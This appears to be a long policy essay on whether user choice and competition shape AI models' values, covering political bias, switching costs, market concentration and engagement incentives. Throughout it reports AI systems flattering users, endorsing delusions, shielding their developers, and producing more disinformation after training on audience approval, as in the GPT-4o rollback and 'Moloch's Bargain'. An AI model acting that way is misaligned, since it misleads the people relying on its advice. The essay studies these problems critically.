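People who choose an assistant for its politics may be going by its reputation rather than its answers. Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" rivals, but Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious questions the most left-wing among those of the major models released by late summer 2025. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a separate preprint that tested ten polarising statements and found Grok's views close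 to those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Developers have since replaced these models, and Grok may have changed. But if these results describe the Grok that Republicans were tagging on X in 2025, its users were not getting the politics they expected.

An assistant may also adapt to its user. *AI Pandering* tested chatbots with simulated liberals and conservatives and found that the chatbots came to endorse the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to the two groups. A liberal and a conservative could therefore both use ChatGPT and each conclude that it shares their politics, so neither would have a political reason to switch.

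### What political sorting could do

If users did sort by politics, their choices could change the assistants as well as their market shares. Törnberg and colleagues took three small open models and trained two copies of each on simulated feedback based on American opinion surveys. One copy got 90 percent of its feedback from simulated Democrats and 10 percent from simulated Republicans, and the other got the reverse. When asked 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly, the two copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 percent of them, depending on the model. The copy trained mostly on feedback from simulated Democrats gave more Democratic answers on average in every run.

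The researchers chose a much sharper split than they expect in today's market. To see what might happen over time, they simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly choose among four models, mostly by political fit. Each model then updates on the feedback of its own users:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar f_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t$$

Here *z* is the model's political position, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and *f̄* is the average position in its users' feedback. The developer trains on that feedback with strength *η* and pulls the model back to the neutral centre with strength *λ*. If the users stay the same, the model settles at *ηf̄*/(*η* + *λ*). In this simulation, an audience that is nine tenths Republican has an average position of 0.32. With *η* at 0.05 and *λ* at 0.01, the researchers' main settings, the model would settle at 0.27, close to its audience. If *λ* were raised to 0.05, it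 would settle at 0.16.

In the simulation, users did switch assistants, so small initial differences attracted different audiences, whose feedback pushed the models further apart. The gap mostly disappeared when every model learned from all users' pooled feedback, and it did not grow when users cared little about political fit. Together with the surveys, this suggests that price and usefulness may be keeping the market from splitting along party lines.

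Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who worked on the survey that rated Grok, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that models with different politics could lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone and people would feel less coerced. He also worried that people would hear only what they already believe. The simulation also implies that users' politics shape a model only if its developer trains it on feedback from its own users, and users have no say in that.

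### Values that users cannot check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can check them. A shopper can see the colour of a coat before paying and taste a brand of tuna after opening the tin. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot readily check even after use. A patient whose surgeon removes a healthy appendix may feel just as well afterwards as one whose appendix was diseased.

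Users notice some of an assistant's values quickly. They learn within a day whether Gemini lectures them, and within a few weeks what it refuses to do. Other values are credence qualities, which users can't easily judge even after using the assistant. A novelist who hears that her first chapter is gripping doesn't know what a more candid assistant would have told her. A person who asks how a new tax works can't easily tell that the answer leaves out one side's best argument, because they are still learning about the subject. This may partly explain why enthusiasts complained about refusals five times as often as about flattery, since refusals are obvious and successful flattery feels like a fair assessment.

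It is also hard for users to tell whether an assistant protects its maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how much more lenient models were about controversies involving their own developer than about those involving other companies. The estimated gap was about six times as large for Grok 4.20 as for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick it was not distinguishable from zero. To notice this, Grok users would have to ask several assistants the same kind of question about several companies.

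A small bias is hard to find even for someone who looks for it. Suppose an assistant should recommend each of two equally good products half the time, but recommends the one from its maker's partner 55 percent of the time. To have a four in five chance of detecting this, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a user would need to ask roughly 780 such questions. Few users will do that, although a tester with a script could do it in an afternoon.

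He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, describe choosing an assistant as a problem of adverse selection, in which people who hire an agent lack the information to tell a good one from a bad one beforehand. They suggest that users may judge an assistant by the explanations and evidence it gives. But in their experiments, 705 Americans checked news headlines with chatbots set up to lean left or right, and people's trust in the headlines moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when its politics differed from their own, and even when it was wrong. A user who finds such a chatbot convincing has therefore learned little about whether it is accurate.

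This weakens both the consent claim and the guarantee Collina and colleagues proved, because both depend on users knowing what they are choosing.

### What documents and tests could change

Published value documents turn some of these hidden traits into promises that people can read before they choose. Anyone can learn from the Model Spec that OpenAI does not want ChatGPT to push its paid plan, and can quote the passage if ChatGPT does so. But few users are likely to look. In Zou's survey, about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, a much simpler matter. Those who knew used more privacy tools, and knowledge predicted that use better than worry did. The knowledge may not have caused the behaviour, but the link is some reason to think that information would affect what people do. Journalists, rival companies and campaigners can also read the documents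 and alert everyone else.

Independent tests are needed to show whether an assistant keeps such promises, and some are already reaching the public. Hindi (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a *Washington Post* test in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments and Gemini presented both left-leaning and right-leaning ones. A newspaper can ask every assistant the same questions and print the answers side by side, a comparison few readers would make themselves.

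Testing is harder when the assistant adapts to the tester. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that questionnaires meant to measure political bias partly measure a model's guess about who is asking, so a single score can misrepresent what most users would hear. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) instead uses scripted users who differ only in a randomly assigned political identity. Each reveals that identity in small talk, asks a political question and presses twice for a direct answer. The audit found that an assistant's political leaning depends on the user and can change from one version to the next. A useful rating would therefore have to cover several kinds of user, and testers would have to repeat it after each update.

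Even good information may not protect people from the assistant they are using. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) analysed the effect on 2,610 people of a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them. All the participants used the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether the warning would have led them to choose a more candid one.

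## How free are users to leave an assistant?

A user who knows she prefers a rival assistant's values still has to switch to it, and may lose money, time, data or habits by doing so. Economists call these losses switching costs. When they are high, developers have less reason to fear that users will leave, which weakens the discipline claim. High switching costs also weaken the consent claim, because someone who stays only to avoid the bother of switching has hardly consented to the assistant's values.

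### What ties a user to an assistant

Memory is the barrier to leaving that is most specific to assistants. ChatGPT can refer to all of a user's past conversations and Gemini can draw on their search history, so both tend to become more useful the longer someone uses them. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect this barrier to grow as assistants turn into agents that shop, book and answer email. A new agent would have to learn from scratch what the old one had learned over years. They also warn that companies may design their services to work best with their own agents.

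Users who switch assistants may leave behind conversations that matter to them, such as a student's year of discussing a thesis with Claude. If they linked the old assistant to their calendar and files, they must connect the new one and decide again what it may see. Some people also grow attached to one model's manner, as the protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o showed.

Habit and defaults keep people who have none of these ties from leaving. PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026) reports that, of 840 Americans surveyed who had used a dedicated AI service, 83 percent had used ChatGPT, 48 percent Gemini and 30 percent Microsoft's Copilot. PYMNTS concludes that most people start with one service and stop there, but its figures suggest more experimenting, since at least 31 percent must have tried both ChatGPT and Gemini.

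The manufacturer's choice of assistant matters more on phones. Among people who had used a built-in assistant, 37 percent had used Google Assistant, almost as many as had used ChatGPT or Gemini. PYMNTS attributes this to years of default placement on Android phones. Google's plan to replace Google Assistant with Gemini would therefore give many people an assistant with different values, even though they chose neither one.

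Employers choose the assistant their staff use at work, and staff can hardly switch without changing jobs. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more firms have come to use several models, but most still concentrate on one. The employer's choice may also influence which assistant people use at home. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* argues that workers who spend hours a day with one assistant grow used to it, much as earlier generations did with office software.

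### When a better assistant is not worth the move

Imagine a user for whom a rival's values are worth $3 a month more than those of her present assistant. Moving would gain her $36 in a year. If it also costs her $40 worth of time, and she looks only a year ahead, she stays. Her developer sees a contented customer, the rival sees nothing, and the market never registers her preference. In general, she leaves only if

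$$v \times T > c$$

where *v* is the monthly value of the better assistant to her, *T* is the number of months she expects to benefit, and *c* is the cost of moving. A patient user who counted on two years would gain $72 and go. But developers replace their models so often that few people can count on an assistant's values lasting that long.

The same calculation shows how much leeway the developer has. With a moving cost of $40 and a horizon of a year, it can make its assistant worse for her by up to $3.33 a month and still keep her. The $6.46 a month that respondents in Zou's survey would hypothetically pay to avoid sponsored answers comes to about $78 a year, almost twice the cost of moving. Users can therefore punish a flagrant change by leaving, but not a slight one. The leeway also grows with the assistant's memory. If memory raises the cost of moving by $10 a year, that cost reaches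 $70 after three years, and the leeway rises to $5.83 a month.

Newcomers limit how far a developer can exploit its settled users, because a person choosing a first assistant has nothing to move. A developer that gives everyone the same assistant cannot exploit settled users without putting off newcomers who notice the difference. Many newcomers remain, since only 35 percent of American desktop users visited an AI assistant in June 2026, up from 25 percent in January 2025, according to Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026). This protection will fade as the market matures, and it fails if a developer personalises its assistant and treats old users differently from new ones.

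Multihoming, or using several competing services at once, makes it easier to leave one of them because the user has already set up an alternative. YipitData, a firm that analyses emailed receipts, followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5 percent of those who had also paid for Claude. Of the 2,439 people who had paid for both, 24.7 percent kept only Claude, 5.0 percent kept only ChatGPT, and about two thirds kept both. People who try a second assistant may already have been more willing to leave, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multihoming.

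### How often paying users leave

Card payments give the broadest evidence. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses anonymised American card records covering 174 million consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. According to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, the main analysis kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the card was more likely to be the person's main one. That left 82 million people.

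In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Depending on the company, 20 to 45 percent of customers were still paying after a year, a lower rate than for many other kinds of subscription. Customers switched more often around major model releases. Many subscribers paid for more than one service, but this became less common as each company's assistant could do more.

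Egan and colleagues then estimated a model of consumer demand. The model has to separate two reasons why someone might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude. She may like AI a great deal, or each service may make the other more useful to her. They found that people differ widely in their taste for AI but much less in their taste for a particular company's version, and that people increasingly treat the services as substitutes. People were also very sensitive to price. They conclude that companies will struggle to raise prices unless one builds an AI model that the others cannot match.

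This counts against the idea that users are trapped. But it is also a problem for the selection claim, because people who see assistants as near substitutes have little reason to prefer one, whether for its values or anything else. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and one of its four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, though he states that Fiserv did not direct the work.

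Other retention figures look contradictory. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports data from PNC, an American bank, showing that the average subscription lasts seven months, which PNC takes as a sign that subscriptions are "getting stickier". If customers left at a constant rate, a seven-month average would mean that one in seven left each month and only about 16 percent remained after a year, which is below the range in the card study. The true share is probably higher, since many subscriptions in a fast-growing market are recent and still running.

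In contrast, YipitData's six-month retention rate of 80.4 percent would imply about 65 percent over a year. Part of the gap may arise because YipitData sampled people who already had a subscription on a given date. These include long-standing customers, who are less likely to leave than new ones.

Even the lowest of these estimates wouldn't fully answer the objection that leaving is hard. A person who cancels ChatGPT Plus may go back to the free version, which card records cannot show. The records also omit most users, who use an assistant for free or through an employer. Free users may leave more easily because they have no subscription to cancel, but they also have no monthly bill to prompt them to reconsider.

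Infobae's *El gasto anual de los británicos en inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a British working paper by Nikhil Datta, Peter John Lambert and Patrick Schneider, who analysed records from 14.2 million bank and card accounts. About a fifth of new Claude subscribers had previously paid for ChatGPT and cancelled. New subscriptions rose 39.5 percent around major Anthropic releases, compared with 10 percent in a randomly chosen period. The researchers date Claude's growth from the launch of Opus 4.5 and the spread of its programming tool, Claude Code. People were able to leave, but nothing in this pattern suggests they left over candour or refusals.

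Paying users are less locked in than critics of the industry tend to assume. Kapoor and colleagues warn about agents, which most of these subscribers did not yet rely on, so their warning could still prove right.

### Who has the users

Market shares changed quickly in 2026, though they differ considerably depending on the measure. Zou's survey counted each person once, by their main assistant. Comscore, a firm that measures online audiences, counted the prompts typed by a panel of 500,000 to a million people. The British researchers counted money paid directly to the companies.

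| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assistant, US survey | June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% |
| Prompts, Comscore panel | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Direct spending, UK accounts | July 2026 | 52.5% | 5.1% | 29.4% |

Counting users gives a casual user as much weight as a programmer who uses Claude all day, while counting prompts or spending gives the programmer more. In Britain, 6.2 percent of Claude's subscribers had plans costing more than £80 a month, compared with 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT had 71.2 percent of active subscribers but 52.5 percent of the spending. Measures of spending also miss most of Gemini's users. A marketing executive told Digiday that Gemini grows because Google includes it in search, Android and its office software, which brings in people "who never went looking for a chatbot".

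On a fourth measure, share of global users, ChatGPT has lost its majority. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, put its share at 46.4 percent at the end of May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. The share first fell below half in March. ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users when Sensor Tower published its report in June, according to *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026).

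An assistant can lose market share without losing users. Comscore found that ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70 to 50 percent between January and June, while overall use of assistants grew. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues) used app-store data up to December 2025 and found that big launches tended to enlarge the whole market, with little evidence that the leading assistants took users from one another. ChatGPT itself grew this way. In Britain, 70.2 percent of buyers of its cheapest plan had never paid for an assistant before.

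Newer rivals' growth is not secure either. The Tribune's *Claude climbs to third spot on web* reports that US cancellations of Claude subscriptions were rising in the summer of 2026, while ChatGPT regained momentum after releasing new models in July.

### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds the results. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For the survey shares,

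$$58^2 + 25^2 + 7^2 = 3{,}364 + 625 + 49 = 4{,}038$$

The remaining 10 percent of users would add at most 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and only if they all used the same assistant. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the authorities presume that a merger in such a market will harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100. A merger of Gemini and Claude would raise it by 350.

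The other measures lead to the same conclusion. Comscore's shares produce a figure of about 3,500 for June, down from about 5,200 in January, and the British spending shares produce about 3,650, down from about 5,500 in December 2025. Concentration fell sharply in half a year but remained at roughly twice the threshold. However, the threshold is used to screen mergers, and exceeding it is no sign of wrongdoing, since a company can reach a large share because people like its product.

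The index also doesn't measure how many sets of values users can choose from. Divided by 10,000, it gives the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same assistant, which is about 40 percent for the survey shares. If, for illustration, any two different assistants agreed on 80 percent of contested questions, the chance that two users would get the same answer to such a question would be 88 percent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8). If ten developers shared the market equally, it would be 82 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). If different assistants agreed only half the time, the chance would be 70 percent in today's market and 55 percent with ten equal developers.

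More competitors would add little variety if they all trained similar assistants. The number of products can also exaggerate the variety, because several may run on the same developer's models. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, relies partly on OpenAI's. Concentration matters more for people whose values no leading assistant shares. Even if they can leave easily, the claim that they consent to an assistant's values fails, because consent requires an acceptable alternative.

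### Making it easier to leave

The easiest remedy is a tool that moves a user's memories. Since late 2025, Anthropic has let people bring memories from ChatGPT and Gemini into Claude. The user asks the old assistant to list what it remembers about them and pastes the answer into the new one. The transfer is only as good as that answer, and it doesn't include connected apps. But it could matter a good deal to users who are close to switching. If it cut the cost of moving in the earlier example from $40 to $15, the user would leave, because any difference above $1.25 a month would be enough.

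European law gives people a right to move their data, but it may not cover everything an assistant stores about them. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has entitled people to receive the personal data they provided to a company in a machine-readable form and, where technically feasible, to have it sent directly to another company. EU regulators' guidance extends this right to data that a company observes as someone uses its service, but not to conclusions the company draws from that data. A transcript in which a user worries about rent would qualify, but a stored note that the user is anxious about money might not. Such notes may make an old assistant hard to replace. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

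In September 2025, in the US case against Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He let Google keep paying phone makers and browser companies for default placement, but in December he limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026. One-year contracts give rival developers a regular chance to bid for the default position, but the phone's manufacturer still picks the winner. The order therefore does more for competition between developers than for users' consent.

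The European Commission has pursued a different remedy, opening proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. If rivals can use those features, a person who replaces Gemini on an Android phone will lose less.

Many software developers can already switch AI models by editing a setting, because they reach the models through a gateway, a service that connects a program to models from many companies. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports data from a gateway run by Vercel, where a typical model's use peaked within four weeks of its launch and had a half-life of about six weeks. Turnover is therefore very fast when switching is nearly effortless. But these developers were moving to the newest model, presumably for its abilities, and nothing suggests that they were comparing values.

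Kapoor and colleagues want to give ordinary users a similar freedom. They propose "agent advocates", agents that act only for the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. The user would control the data the agent relies on, which should make it easier to replace the model underneath. This would require open technical standards, rules that stop the dominant platforms from shutting such agents out, and wide public access to computing power and to capable models that those platforms do not own. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents controlled by platforms to prevail by default, because the platforms already have the users and the data. Somebody would still have to train the model inside an agent advocate, and the agent would have that model's values, but a user who disliked them could change the model and keep everything else.

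## What does competing for approval and attention do to an assistant's values?

Even if a user could switch assistants freely, her choices would only push developers towards whatever makes her stay. If she stays with the assistant that praises her novel and leaves the one that tells her the middle chapters drag, developers have an incentive to build assistants that praise users' work. This objection is compatible with much of the selection and discipline claims, since its point is that users' choices do shape assistants, but for the worse.

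Competition can affect an assistant's values through training and revenue. Developers use people's approval to decide which answers a model should give and which version to release, and they earn more from people who keep using the product. Both can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than be accurate or serve their interests. Revenue also gives developers a reason to increase engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product.

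### From a thumbs-up to a habit

Developers train their models to give answers that people rate highly, but they reward other qualities too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores each answer with several reward signals, including whether it is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the company includes and how much weight it gives each one.

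Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a restaurant. To use invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on approval, the candid answer wins only if

$$0.8(1-w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.8w$$

which means that *w* must be below 0.4. With a weight of 0.3 the model learns candour, and with a weight of 0.5 it learns flattery, though nobody at the company has decided that flattery is good.

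Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that training tends to favour approval because approval is easy to measure. Users can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, and collecting the rating costs almost nothing. If a user opens a restaurant on an assistant's bad advice, it may take two years to fail, and the developer will probably never hear about it. They add that testing single conversations can miss harm that builds up through many small nudges.

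Approval also helps decide which models reach the public. In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version to a small random group of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of users on the old version. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an essay on an online forum, argues that releasing an update only if it keeps users coming back works much like a step of training towards that goal. Imagine 50 proposed updates, half of which make the assistant slightly more flattering and half slightly more candid. If 60 percent of the flattering updates and 40 percent of the candid ones pass the test, the developer releases 15 flattering updates and 10 candid ones. The assistant becomes more flattering by a net five updates, even if no engineer intended that.

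This filter is probably weaker than the ratings used in training. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in roughly a year. The filter passes or fails a whole package of changes at once, so it gives little information about any one trait, whereas a reward signal acts on every answer the model produces in training.

### Public leaderboards

Developers also compete for approval on public rankings. The best known, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

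Testing many versions raises the best score even if none of them is better. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by about 10 points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high. That error would shrink as the published model collected new votes. The effect of selecting for whatever pleases voters would remain, because versions also differ in style and the published one is the one whose style people liked.

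Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. A company with more of this data can train its models on the kinds of questions voters ask. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, including how it counted open models.

Meta's entry shows that the ranking can reward a model's conversational manner. Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version that people could download ranked far lower, and its users did not get the manner that voters had approved of.

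A vote on such a site is also a poor guide to an assistant's candour, because the voter sees one exchange, usually has nothing at stake in the answer, and never finds out whether the advice worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering. The updated model praised virtually any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it as supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI wrote that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

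OpenAI published two accounts of GPT-4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to offer users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The second, published on 2 May, is more detailed.

The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Roughly the same thing happens in the restaurant example when the weight on approval rises above 0.4. OpenAI added that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

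OpenAI's standard tests of the new model mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its pre-release tests didn't cover sycophancy, even though the Model Spec told models to avoid it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' approval, despite its testers' unease.

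The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays *New York Times* reporting, puts more emphasis on growth. According to that reporting, the share of users who came back each day or week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success, and one version of the update, called "HH" internally, won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. In its own account, OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things, but does not say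 how much they counted in this decision.

Public complaints helped get the flattering ChatGPT model withdrawn within days, long before many people could have left, so users did discipline the developer. But users' approval had also helped produce the model and then led OpenAI to release it. The complaints worked because the flattery was crude enough for people to post screenshots and laugh at it. An update that made ChatGPT only slightly too agreeable might have passed the same tests without provoking complaints.

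OpenAI's remedy is sensible, but it also fits poorly with the argument from user choice, because under it the developer decides when its users' approval counts. The company committed to blocking future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It described users' feedback as critical, but wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

Other developers face the same pressures. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) called sycophancy an industry-wide problem and thought removing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

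### How developers earn from attention

How a developer charges affects what kind of use it wants. With a flat subscription, it earns from people who keep paying, and every extra message adds to its computing bill. If a plan costs $20 a month and 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays 20 months and pays $400. Cutting cancellations to 4 percent raises that to 25 months and $500. The developer therefore gains from an assistant that people want to keep, but not from a conversation that takes forty messages when it needed only four.

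Advertising rewards developers for longer conversations. Suppose each message costs the developer 0.2 cents to answer and brings in 0.4 cents from advertisers. A user who sends 300 messages a month earns the developer a profit of 60 cents, and one who sends 600 earns it $1.20. If a flat-fee subscriber doubles her messages in the same way, the developer spends another 60 cents and earns nothing more. The difference is smaller in practice because someone who uses an assistant every day is probably less likely to cancel. Anderson and colleagues point out that charging by usage, as developers do with many business customers, can also reward continued interaction when the user would be better off with less.

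Developers have made different choices about advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, and it began showing them in February. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. Microsoft already ran ads in Copilot. Meta had started using people's conversations with its assistant to choose which ads they see on its social networks. Google sold ads beside the AI answers in its search engine, but the head of its AI laboratory said in January that it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app.

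An assistant can carry advertisements and still give honest answers, as many newspapers do. OpenAI's promise and the Model Spec's rule against pursuing revenue forbid the most obvious abuse, recommending a product because its maker paid. It is harder to write a rule against making conversations slightly longer than they need to be. Some ChatGPT users already suspect it of doing this with the offers that end many of its answers, such as an offer to turn its advice into a table. Such an offer may be useful, a bid for more of the user's time, or both, and the user cannot tell which from the offer itself.

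### Do people go back to an assistant that flatters them?

The objection depends on users rewarding flattery. The most cited evidence that they do comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study began by measuring how often assistants take the user's side. It gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests and statements, including ordinary questions about personal problems and descriptions of lying or forging a signature. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or proposed 49 percent more often than people did. The study also included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. All came from people the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

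These rates cover only answers that took a clear side, and models often didn't take one. On the questions about personal problems, the typical model's rate is based on 885 of about 3,000 answers. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they classified the neutral answers in other ways.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In their messages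 to the other person, 75 percent of participants who got the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got the flattering one.

People nevertheless rated the flattering version's answers as better and trusted it more, and many called it objective or fair. Their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13 percent higher, which in the live conversations was a rise from about 4.7 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Nobody checked whether participants did return.

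The comparison also exaggerates how much people like flattery. In the live experiment, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Few people would choose to go back to an adviser who condemns them whatever they say. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot and explain that participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Their experiments show that people prefer an assistant that always sides with them to one that never does, but provide less evidence about how a flattering assistant would compare with a fair one that asks what the other person had said first.

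Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve sycophancy and that regulators could require tests for it before release. Their results make that plausible, but Cheng and colleagues did not study an actual market.

### What happened when models competed for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated a small market of this kind. (Some writers on AI use Moloch, the name of a god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that makes everyone worse off.) Two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played an audience of twenty people, who compared two messages at a time and picked one. El and Zou trained the two models on the winning messages. One training method used only the choices, and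 the other also used the audience's stated reasons. A separate model then checked the results for falsehoods and other harmful content.

Training usually made the models more successful and more harmful. Harmful behaviour rose in nine of ten comparisons between trained and untrained models, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's summary gives the increases as percentages of the starting rate, which makes small changes look large. The table shows each headline figure beside the actual rates behind it and the average over both models and both training methods.

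| Behaviour | Headline increase | Average increase | Rates behind the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 14.0% | 29.1% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 12.5% | 9.8% | 26.69% to 30.01% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 22.3% | 25.4% | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 16.3% | 22.1% | 1.60% to 1.86% |
| Disinformation in posts | 188.6% | 71.1% | 1.66% to 4.79% |

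The largest increase in misrepresentation was 57 percent, for Qwen, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent of its sales pitches. With 1,024 products, that is a change from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15. Qwen's pitches won 50.08 percent of contests against the untrained model, so in this case more deception came with almost no increase in sales.

The two models differ even more on posts about the news. Under one training method, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts but fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent in Llama's, and Llama's posts still became more popular. Competing for attention can therefore make a model more truthful, at least if the model invents a good deal before training. Some of the headline pairings also seem to oversimplify the data. For example, the summary pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in campaign disinformation, but the gain is Llama's and the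 rise is Qwen's.

El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and they chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. The rest of the audience was simulated, and the models were far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. The models played sellers, candidates and influencers, whose job is to persuade strangers, whereas an assistant has a continuing relationship with its user, who may notice when the advice turns out badly. Still, the finding that training on an audience's choices can introduce falsehoods nobody asked for applies to assistants too. The table suggests that the size of this effect, and sometimes its direction, depends heavily on the model.

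### Evidence that flattery has limits

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence against the objection. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a list of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to share with a stranger and how to estimate someone's tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided, either straight away or after talking for a few minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some got a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, and others got the same chatbot with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

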